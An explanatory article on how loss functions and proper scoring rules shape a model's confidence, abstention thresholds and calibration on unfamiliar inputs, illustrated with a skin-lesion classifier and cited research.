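# Designing loss functions that make models cautious on unfamiliar inputs

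## What a loss function settles and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A loss function takes the model's output on one example and the correct answer, and returns a number that grows as the output gets worse. Training adjusts the model's numbers to make the average loss over all the training examples as small as possible. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, instead uses a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed.

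The choice of loss changes what a model learns to output, even from the same data. Suppose nine patients in ten wait one day for an appointment and the tenth waits 41 days. A model that minimises the squared error will predict the mean, 5 days. A model that minimises the absolute error will predict the median, 1 day. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give both as standard results. Much of the skill in choosing a loss is working out in advance which quantity it will make the model predict.

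A loss function scores a model on examples that the developer has. Once in use, the model also receives kinds of input that nobody collected, and on these it may hedge, decline to answer, or answer with false confidence. The running example is a skin-lesion classifier that takes a photograph of a lesion and gives the probabilities that it is benign and that it is malignant. Of its training photographs, 95% show benign lesions. A doctor then gives it a photograph of a condition that is not in the training set.

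The 95% is an invented figure, and real collections can be less lopsided. *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images* reports 8,061 benign and 1,954 malignant images in the 2018 training set of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs public competitions in this field. About 80% of those images are benign.

### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and confidence

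The training distribution is the population of cases from which the training examples come. For the lesion classifier, those cases are the patients of the clinics that supplied the photographs, as photographed with those clinics' cameras. An unfamiliar input, also called "out of distribution", is unlike the examples the model trained on. The doctor's unknown condition is one such input, and an ordinary mole photographed with a new type of camera may be another.

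In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem use "unfamiliar" more narrowly, only for inputs to which one of the model's answers still applies, such as a dog of a new breed shown to a cat-or-dog classifier. A picture of a pizza would not count. The lesion example fits their definition because the unknown condition is either benign or malignant.

Unfamiliar inputs are common in dermatology. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) worked with cases from a remote dermatology service, where 26 common conditions made up around 80% of the total. The rest were spread over hundreds of rarer conditions, some with only a single case, which is too few for a classifier to learn from. In the 2019 ISIC competition, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belonged to an "unknown" category with no counterpart in the training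 set, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

Confidence is the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is right, as in "benign, 90%". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence right. A model that gets only 60% of such answers right is overconfident.

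Li and Hoiem trained a classifier to recognise gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on the faces of younger and older people. It was 12 times more likely to give a wrong answer with 99% confidence on these faces than on faces from the original age range. A model can therefore be reasonably well calibrated on one population and badly overconfident on another, so calling a model "calibrated" means little without specifying the population.

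### Three questions that people run together

Somebody who asks whether a loss makes a model cautious may have any of these in mind:

1. Given what the model can tell about an input, which report has the lowest expected loss?
2. Does training bring the model to that report on familiar inputs?
3. What does the model output where it had no data?

A loss function determines which report has the lowest expected loss under a given set of probabilities. Suppose that among lesions that look just like the one in a photograph, 70% are benign. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and its expected value is lowest when the model reports a 70% chance that the lesion is benign. This makes it a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. A loss that only counts errors is lowest when the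 model answers "benign", and it gives no credit for reporting the 30% chance that the lesion is not. Both calculations take the 70% as given. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that an action can be the best possible one under a set of beliefs even if those beliefs match reality poorly.

Whether training teaches a network to give the report that the loss rewards on familiar inputs depends on the network, the amount of data and the length of training. A network large enough to memorise its training photographs can lower its log loss by reporting 99.9% confidence in the recorded label of each one, including those whose lookalikes are benign only 70% of the time. A developer can catch this by comparing confidence with outcomes on held-out photographs from the same clinics.

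Neither the arithmetic nor that check covers a photograph of a kind the training set lacks. The quantity that training makes small is

average training loss = (1/N) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N) ],

where N is the number of training photographs, f(x₁) is the model's output on the first of them, y₁ is the correct answer for it and ℓ is the loss. The doctor's photograph is not among the x's. Take two models that agree on every training photograph and differ on the doctor's, one reporting 55% benign and the other 99.9%. Their average training loss is the same to the last decimal place. Average training loss places no direct constraint on what a model outputs where it had no data.

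Li and Hoiem offer this as a simple explanation of the overconfidence they found, calling predictions in such regions "unregulated and unstable". Engelke and colleagues attribute it to the flexibility of neural networks. A model that assumes almost nothing about how the data arise can fit nearly any pattern. This flexibility helps greatly between data points but leaves the model's behaviour arbitrary where there are no data. They add that any statistical guarantee in those regions requires a further assumption.

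*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides good evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies had the same data, architecture and loss, and differed only in the random numbers that initialised the last stage of training. The researchers then plotted confidence against outcomes for two of the copies, separately for each type of camera. The two curves were nearly identical on the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different on a fifth type that was absent from it. A developer who tested the copies only on the four familiar types could not have known which one to prefer.

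The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the ten copies varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). They also saw the pattern at a larger scale, when they repeatedly trained a standard image classifier. The standard deviation of its accuracy across trainings was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them.

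The loss still affects outputs far from the training data, because the same parameters produce the outputs on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The effect may even be regular. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise average training loss if the model gave it for every input. Researchers had to discover this tendency of networks by experiment, because the formula for the loss does not imply it.

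### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

Confidence can be low for two different reasons, usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. If 30% of the lesions that look like this one turn out to be malignant, another thousand photographs of them will not make the next one more predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. The doctor's photograph is an example, because a dermatologist who had treated the condition might recognise it at once.

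Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge depends on what information the observer has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which most people call random, though someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, a lesion that is ambiguous in a photograph may be clear to a pathologist with a tissue sample.

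Researchers disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, considers a learner who has narrowed the candidates down to two models that predict different answers with probability 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the candidates disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain.

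For unfamiliar inputs, the weak spot in the definition is the phrase "more data would reduce it", which leaves unspecified which data is meant. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem that has only two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. The label at input 1 is determined by a hidden bit, which is set once at the start by another fair coin flip and has no influence on anything at input 0. The uncertainty about the label at input 1 is one bit after ten training examples and still one bit after ten million, because none of them carries any information about the hidden bit. A single observation at input 1 removes all of that uncertainty.

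Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data come from. In a noisy version of the problem, where a small fraction of the training examples have input 1, the training set barely helps until its size is roughly one divided by that fraction. If a condition occurs in one in 100,000 patients, a clinic's 10,000 photographs are therefore almost no help in classifying it. The lesion classifier's developers could double their collection from the same clinics and remain just as uncertain about the doctor's photograph, though a handful of labelled cases from a specialist hospital might resolve that uncertainty.

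Bickford Smith and colleagues list as misleading a claim from an influential 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, that a model's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty rises whenever an input is unfamiliar. They prefer to start from a decision and its loss function, and define uncertainty as the loss someone expects when they take the best action given their beliefs. With squared error this is the variance, and with log loss it is the entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Two people facing different decisions may therefore be right to measure the same lack of knowledge differently.

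### When answering pays

For a classifier that may decline to answer, the decision is simple enough to solve in three lines. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost L, and abstention (saying "I don't know", or referring the patient on) earn 0. If the probability of being right is p, then answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice only when p(1 + L) exceeds L, that is, when

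p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold.

| Cost of a wrong answer, L | Answering threshold | Average payoff from answering when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

If a wrong answer carries no penalty (L = 0), a wild guess can raise the score but never lower it, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. To get a threshold of 0.99, a designer has to make the penalty for a wrong answer 99 times the reward for a right one. In their experiments on abstention, Kang and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts their threshold at 0.8.

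The rule goes back to Chow's (1970) pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates it in terms of costs. An error has a cost of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection some fixed amount. The best strategy is to reject whenever the chance of error exceeds the cost of rejecting. The payoffs above describe the same problem in different units. Subtracting each payoff from 1 and dividing by 1 + L gives a cost of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and 1/(1 + L) for an abstention. The best strategy is therefore to abstain when the chance of error is above 1/(1 + L), or equivalently when the chance of being right is below L/(1 + L).

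A hospital may find it hard to decide how large a loss to assign to abstention. It could instead fix the highest error rate it will accept among the answers given, or the smallest share of patients who must get an answer. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the model picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it only if that loss is below a cut-off.

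Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the classifier withdraw 100 answers. Each had a 19% to 20% chance of being wrong, so the change removes between 19 and 20 errors on average, and we can calculate this without biopsy results.

Chow's rule requires p to be the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds may help with errors that recur on familiar inputs, but they do little for the doctor's photograph, for which the model could report almost any probability.

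### What caution means for the unknown lesion

The cautious output is to abstain and send the patient to a dermatologist, as Guha Roy and colleagues also suggest for conditions missing from the training data. A classifier that can only report probabilities can get the same result by keeping both probabilities below the threshold. At L = 4, any reported probability of "benign" between 20% and 80% leads to a referral.

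When an image is uninformative, reporting the share of benign lesions in the training set, 95%, is not cautious, because it exceeds the threshold of 0.8 and the patient is sent home. The figure also describes the wrong population, since there is no reason to expect conditions missing from the training set to be benign as often as those in it.

Calling every unfamiliar image malignant is hardly better. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues (2022) found that the 25 best entries in the 2019 ISIC competition classified 47.1% of images from categories absent from the training data as malignant. They warn that in a clinic this would mean a substantial number of unnecessary biopsies.

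A missed melanoma is much worse than a needless biopsy, but a single penalty L treats the two errors alike. If the penalty is instead 99 for a wrong "benign" and 4 for a wrong "malignant", the classifier needs more than 99% confidence to send a patient home and more than 80% to call a lesion malignant. It now refers a patient whose lesion it considers 95% likely to be benign. It also refers many patients with ordinary moles that it is 97% sure are benign, which is the right decision under the new penalty. At L = 4, each of those "benign" answers was worth 0.85 on average, while a referral is worth 0. Raising the penalty for errors makes the classifier more cautious about familiar moles as much as about unknown conditions.

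## Working out which confidence a loss rewards

An answering threshold of 0.8 is useful only if answers reported with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. When an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest at a report of 70% under some loss functions and at 100% under others, while under a third kind it is the same whatever the model reports. A designer can work out which kind a loss function is with a few lines of algebra before training anything.

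### The test

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, given everything the model can tell about the input, and let c be the confidence it reports. A loss on confidence needs one formula for right answers and another for wrong ones. The expected loss from reporting c is

p × (loss at c when right) + (1 − p) × (loss at c when wrong).

The test is to hold p fixed and find the c that minimizes the expected loss. A scoring rule is proper if c = p is always among the best reports, and strictly proper if it is always the only best report. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for rewards, where the best report has the largest expected value. The theory is older than its use in machine learning. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), it took shape during the 1970s as a way to assess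 forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

| Scoring | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best report when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (lower is better) | −ln c | −ln(1 − c) | 0.7 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | (1 − c)² | c² | 0.7 |
| Linear score (higher is better) | c | 1 − c | 1 |
| Right-or-wrong scoring (higher is better) | 1 | 0 | any |

For log loss, the expected loss is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope as c changes is −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. For the Brier score, the expected loss is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Its slope is 2(c − p), which is also zero only at c = p, so both losses are strictly proper.

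The linear score favors extreme reports over honest ones, even though it also gives more credit for confidence in right answers and less for confidence in wrong ones. Its expected value is pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)c. This is linear in c, so the best report is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. When p is 0.7, an honest report scores 0.58 on average and a report of 1 scores 0.70. When p is 0.3, the best report is 0. Turned into a loss, the linear score is the absolute error again, and the report that minimizes it is the median, which is 1 when 70% of outcomes are ones and 30% are zeros.

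Right-or-wrong scoring has an expected value of p, the probability that the model's answer is right, whatever confidence the model reports. An honest report scores the same on average as any other, so the score is proper but gives no incentive for honesty. Gneiting and Raftery's version for classifiers, the zero-one score, gives credit when the class with the highest reported probability occurs. The score depends on which class the model ranks first, but it is the same whether the model gives that class 51% or 99.9%.

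The test also shows how adjustments that developers make for other reasons change the best report. Suppose 95% of a lesion classifier's training photographs are benign, and its developers multiply the log loss on malignant lesions by 19 so that both classes count equally. If p is now the probability that a lesion is malignant, the best report becomes 19p/(19p + 1 − p), so a lesion with a 5% chance of being malignant should get a report of 50%. The weighting may be justified, but comparing that 50% with a threshold meant for probabilities would be a mistake. Label smoothing and focal loss, two popular modifications of log loss, also make the best report differ from p.

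Models that predict quantities can have the same problem. Suppose a model predicts a patient's waiting time by giving a mean and a variance. One criterion that Gneiting and Raftery examine adds the squared error of the mean to the stated variance. A smaller stated variance always lowers this total, so the model scores best by giving a variance of zero, as if its prediction were certain. Log loss with a normal distribution avoids this because it divides the squared error by the stated variance, so understating the variance raises the average loss.

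A strictly proper rule penalizes both hedging and overconfidence. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.6 or 0.8 gives a higher expected loss than reporting 0.7.

This remains true when the model is unsure about p itself. Suppose a lesion could be either of two equally common conditions that look alike, one benign in 90% of cases and the other in 50%. The expected loss is a weighted average with weights p and 1 − p, so averaging it over the two conditions gives the same formula with p = 0.7. Under any strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore 0.7, the same as for a single condition that is benign in 70% of cases. Reporting less confidence because the condition is unknown would increase the expected loss.

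### What a miss costs

Strictly proper rules agree on the best report but differ in how much a model loses by missing it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this loss the miscalibration penalty. It is the expected score from reporting p minus the expected score from reporting c. For the Brier score it works out as (c − p)². For log loss it is

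p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)),

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, is useful for comparison. It takes the probability that the model gave to what happened and divides it by √(c² + (1 − c)²), as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) set out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The penalties when p = 0.7 are as follows.

| Report | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score |
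|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.090 | unlimited | 0.062 |

The columns are in different units, so values can be compared only within a column. The Brier score penalizes overstating confidence by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2. Log loss penalizes the overstatement nearly twice as much as the understatement, and the spherical score penalizes it less.

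Log loss penalizes reports close to 0 or 1, whether they are above or below the true probability, so it does not always penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. For example, a language model's best guess on an obscure question might have only a 30% chance of being right. Compared with reporting 0.3, an overconfident report of 0.5 raises the expected loss by 0.082, while an underconfident report of 0.1 raises it by 0.154.

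Tan and colleagues define a rule as having an underconfidence bias if, for every p, it penalizes reporting too much more than reporting too little by the same amount. The Brier score has no such bias, and log loss doesn't meet the definition because it penalizes overreporting more only when p is above 0.5. One of their own schemes meets it. For a reported confidence c, the scheme gives a score of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At p = 0.7, a report of 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.130, and a report of 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. At p = 0.3, a report of 0.5 lowers it by 0.036, and a report of 0.1 lowers it by 0.024. This pattern suits a designer who is particularly worried about high confidence.

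How much the pattern matters depends on how far the model falls short of the optimum. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found the theory, observed in a 1971 paper that an ideal respondent answers every proper rule in the same way. Any reason to prefer one rule must therefore come from how real respondents depart from the ideal. Sono's Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), quotes this part of Savage's paper at length.

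In an extreme case, a model can only say "unsure", which counts as 0.5, or "confident", which counts as 0.9. When p is 0.7, "unsure" has the better expected score under log loss, "confident" has the better one under the spherical score, and the two expected Brier scores are equal. A finer scale removes most of the difference. Tan and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a model limited to a fixed set of values does best by reporting one of the two allowed values closest to p on either side. If the scale is whole percentages, the choice of scoring rule can therefore change the best report by at most one percentage point.

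For neural networks, the slope of the loss matters as well as its value. A classifier usually computes a raw score z and converts it to a probability, c = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training changes z in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to z, which on average is c − p for log loss and 2c(1 − c)(c − p) for the Brier score. If c is 0.999 and p is 0.7, these slopes are about 0.3 and 0.0006, so log loss lowers z about 500 times faster. Under the Brier score, a network that is extremely overconfident on familiar inputs could take a very long time to correct.

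The drawback of log loss is that a single wrong answer reported with certainty makes the average loss infinite. Savage had heard people call this a decisive objection, and he suggested an approximate version of the rule that forbids probabilities below about one in a thousand. This limits the loss to about 6.9, but the model then has no reason to distinguish a 99.9% chance from a 99.999% chance.

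### A proper rule is a bundle of answer-or-abstain bets

The differences between these rules have a simple explanation, which starts from the decision whether to answer. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one cost L, and the answering threshold was t = L/(1 + L). Dividing all the payoffs by 1 + L leaves the decision unchanged and gives tidier numbers. A right answer now earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t, and abstaining still earns 0. The expected payoff from answering is

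p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

Now suppose that the model has to report c before anybody chooses the threshold. The system will answer if t turns out to be below c and abstain otherwise. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the model's average payoff is

∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2 when the answer is right, and

−∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²/2 when it is wrong.

Doubling these gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The first equals 1 − (1 − c)², so the two are the Brier losses with the sign reversed, plus a bonus of 1 for being right. The bonus does not depend on c, so it doesn't change the best confidence to report for a given answer. It does affect which answer scores highest, which matters when a language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026)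 reaches the same formula from rewards on a slightly different scale.

The bets show why the Brier loss rewards honest confidence. When p is 0.7, a model that reports 0.9 commits the system to answering at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and every one of those bets loses money on average. The average loss is 0.1 over a range of width 0.2, which comes to 0.02, and doubling that gives the Brier penalty of 0.04. If the model reports 0.5 instead, the system turns down the bets at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, all of which would have made money on average, and forgoes the same amount.

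Some thresholds can be more likely than others. If each threshold t has weight w(t), the penalty for reporting c is the sum of |t − p| × w(t) over all the thresholds between p and c. Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that, under some technical conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes has this form. The rule is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds has some weight.

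*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. Let R(c) be the reward when the answer is right and W(c) the reward when it is wrong. If honesty is best when the true probability is t, the slope of the expected reward must be zero there:

t × R′(t) + (1 − t) × W′(t) = 0.

Therefore R′(t)/(1 − t) equals −W′(t)/t. If we call this common value w(t), then R′(t) = (1 − t)w(t) and W′(t) = −t × w(t). These are the payoffs of the bet at threshold t, multiplied by the weight w(t). Raising the report slightly past t adds that bet to the bundle.

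We can therefore describe any smooth proper rule by its weights. Gneiting and Raftery give uniform weights for the Brier score and weights of 1/(t(1 − t)) for log loss. The formula that produces these weights also produces those for the spherical score.

| Threshold | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 101 | 1.0 |

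When p is 0.7, a report of 0.9 crosses the thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and a report of 0.5 crosses those between 0.5 and 0.7. Log loss gives more weight to the higher range, while the spherical score gives more weight to the lower one. The weights of log loss grow so fast near 0 and 1 that their total is infinite, which is why its penalty is unlimited.

A hospital with one fixed threshold is the other extreme, with all the weight on a single bet. If the threshold is 0.8 and p is 0.7, reports of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.79 all make the system abstain and score zero, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Training on it can teach a classifier whether a lesion's probability is above or below 0.8, but the reported number carries no other information. If the hospital moves its threshold to 0.9, it will need to retrain the classifier.

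### Putting precision where errors are expensive

The hospital in the earlier example sends patients home only when the reported probability of "benign" is above 0.99, and refers everyone between 0.2 and 0.99. If the model reports 0.6 for a lesion whose true probability is 0.5, the error does no harm because the patient is referred either way. But if it reports 0.995 when the true probability is 0.95, the hospital sends home someone with a 1 in 20 chance of cancer.

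The Brier score penalizes the harmless error more than the dangerous one, at 0.010 versus 0.002. Log loss does better, with penalties of 0.020 and 0.071 respectively, but only because the important threshold happens to be near 1.

A designer can do better still by choosing the weights, for example by keeping the Brier score and adding a single bet at the 0.99 threshold with a weight of 10. This adds 10 × (0.99 − 0.95) = 0.4 to the loss for the dangerous error and leaves the loss for the harmless one at 0.010. The new rule is strictly proper because sums of proper rules are proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, and the Brier part keeps some weight on every interval. A network cannot learn from the added bet in this form, because the bet's loss jumps at 0.99 and is flat on both sides, so in practice the designer would spread the extra weight over a band of thresholds around 0.99.

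Savage recommended the same approach for human experts. In his example, a questioner wants to know whether a team will win, lose or draw, and offers payments under which little money changes hands if the team draws. The respondent then has little reason to think hard about the probability of a draw, which is a problem only if the questioner cares about draws. He concluded that the rule should make the respondent "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know". A network with limited capacity has a similar allocation problem, and the weights in the loss influence which errors training removes first.

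Extra weight makes the model's reports more precise, but not necessarily more cautious. The bet at 0.99 also penalises a report of 0.985 when the true probability is 0.995, because that report leads to a referral for a patient who could safely have gone home. A designer who wants fewer dangerous errors and will accept more referrals should change the penalties in the decision itself, which moves the threshold.

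### When only the winner is paid

All of this assumes that training maximises the expected score. A proper rule can lose its effect if something changes the score before it becomes a reward.

Ranking forecasters by score can reward them for overstating their confidence. Suppose 100 forecasters each give a probability for the same event, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. The winner will be whoever reported the number closest to the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and says so will lose to every higher report if the event happens, and to every lower report if it does not. Reporting 1 gives a 70% chance of first place, possibly shared, even though it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. Another strictly proper rule would produce the same ranking on a single event. *Accuracy, Estimates,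 and Representation Results* includes a proof that under any such rule, a report closer to the outcome gets the better score.

Savage noticed the problem in school examinations. A student competing for a single prize should maximise the chance of having the highest score, which may require different answers from those that maximise the expected score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who are paid according to a proper scoring rule but also care about beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

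Forecasters can be scored against each other without changing which report is best for them. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* describes contests that pay each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. Forecasters can't affect the others' scores, so subtracting that average doesn't change their best report.

The same distinction applies to training. Suppose a developer samples eight attempts at a question, all with the same answer but with different stated confidence, and continues training only on the attempt with the best score. That will be the most confident attempt if the answer is right and the least confident if it is wrong. An attempt that honestly states 70% confidence will rarely be kept in either case, however good the scoring rule. Subtracting the average score of the other seven attempts from each score would not have caused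 this problem.

Dividing by a baseline can be even worse. Weather forecasters often use skill scores, which measure a forecast's improvement over a simple reference as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

Applying the formula to one case at a time can badly distort the lesion classifier's reports. If the reference forecast always gives a 5% chance of malignancy, its Brier loss is 0.9025 on a malignant lesion and 0.0025 on a benign one. Dividing the classifier's loss by the reference's therefore gives errors on benign lesions 361 times the weight of errors on malignant ones. For a lesion with a 70% chance of being malignant, the report with the best expected skill score is 0.6%. The distortion shrinks if the developer averages the losses over many cases before dividing,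 and for the Brier skill score it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### What the rule cannot change

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting the estimate that its internal computation supports, but it cannot make that estimate cautious on an unfamiliar input.

Suppose the network's computation on the doctor's photograph of an unknown condition supports a 99.9% chance that the lesion is benign. By that estimate, the expected log loss is 0.008 for reporting 99.9% and 0.36 for reporting 70%, so the loss favors reporting the network's actual estimate, even though it is overconfident. Switching to the Brier score or redesigning the loss weights only changes the size of a penalty that is never applied to this photograph, because it is not in the training set.

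Savage described a related difficulty with human experts. An oil company asks a geologist whether to drill a well, and promises to pay according to a proper rule once the yield is known. If the geologist advises against drilling and the company agrees, nobody learns the yield, so the company cannot apply the rule. A hospital that retrains its classifier on its own patients has the same problem. Specialists diagnose the patients whom the classifier refers, but most of those it sends home with a confident "benign" never get a specialist's diagnosis, so its most dangerous errors are the least likely to appear in the next training set. The hospital could recover some of the missing diagnoses by following up a random sample of the patients it sends home.

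## Why models trained on a sound loss still come out overconfident

Networks can also be overconfident about ordinary moles from the clinics that supplied their training photographs, even when the loss is strictly proper and the training set contains thousands of similar cases. This overconfidence starts when a large network classifies every training photograph correctly, because it cannot do the same for new ones.

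### How training pushes confidence past accuracy

The raw score of a two-class classifier is the log-odds of its answer, ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is its confidence. Suppose a lesion classifier gives every answer with the same log-odds s, and is right about every training photograph but only 95% of new ones. A right answer has a log loss of ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a wrong one costs exactly s more. Therefore

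training loss = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), and

test loss = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) + 0.05s.

The training loss keeps falling as s grows. The test loss has slope c − 0.95, where c is the model's confidence, so the test loss is lowest when c is 95%, at s = ln 19, or about 2.94.

| Log-odds s | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.257 |
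| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

Once its log-odds exceed about 13.9, this classifier has a higher test loss than one that reports 50% for every photograph, even though it is still right 95% of the time.

A network can become more confident without changing any of its answers by multiplying the weights of its last layer by a constant greater than one. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out that log loss reaches its minimum on a training set only if the weights grow without limit. They trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked its loss on test images. After 150 passes through the training set, the average test loss began to rise entirely because of images the network got wrong, while its loss on the images it got right kept falling.

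Stopping training at that point can leave the model less accurate, because accuracy may still be improving. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss was overfitting. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the stopping point with the best calibration, they got a significantly higher test error. As a compromise, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuing to train, but using the less certain predictions of a frozen early copy of the network to restrain the later ones.

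### How the pattern changed with newer networks

Guo and colleagues made this problem widely known. They measured expected calibration error by sorting answers into 15 bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Across six image datasets and four document datasets, most networks had an error between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s.

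"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that calibration got worse as networks got deeper or wider, and better as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increased. The paper does not claim to establish causes, but both trends are consistent with the arithmetic above. A bigger network can fit its training set more completely, and weight decay penalizes the larger weights needed to scale up the outputs.

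Not every current network is overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences. In one family, the calibration error after a standard correction stayed at 0.0185 when the pretraining data increased roughly 300-fold. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

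Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a still newer generation of image models tends to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2% of ordinary test images but had a calibration error of 0.094 because it was underconfident. An older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (0.038). On four medical datasets, including one of skin images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Developers of a lesion classifier therefore can't tell from results on everyday photographs whether it will be overconfident or underconfident.

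### The condition under which a proper loss gives calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, shows that under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss can't be lowered by a rule that changes its reported probabilities without looking at the input. An example of such a rule is "whenever the model reports 99.995%, report 95% instead".

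To prove this, we can look at all the cases in which the model reports v. If the event happens in a share v of them, v is already the best single report, because the loss is proper. If it happens in some other share, reporting that share instead lowers the loss.

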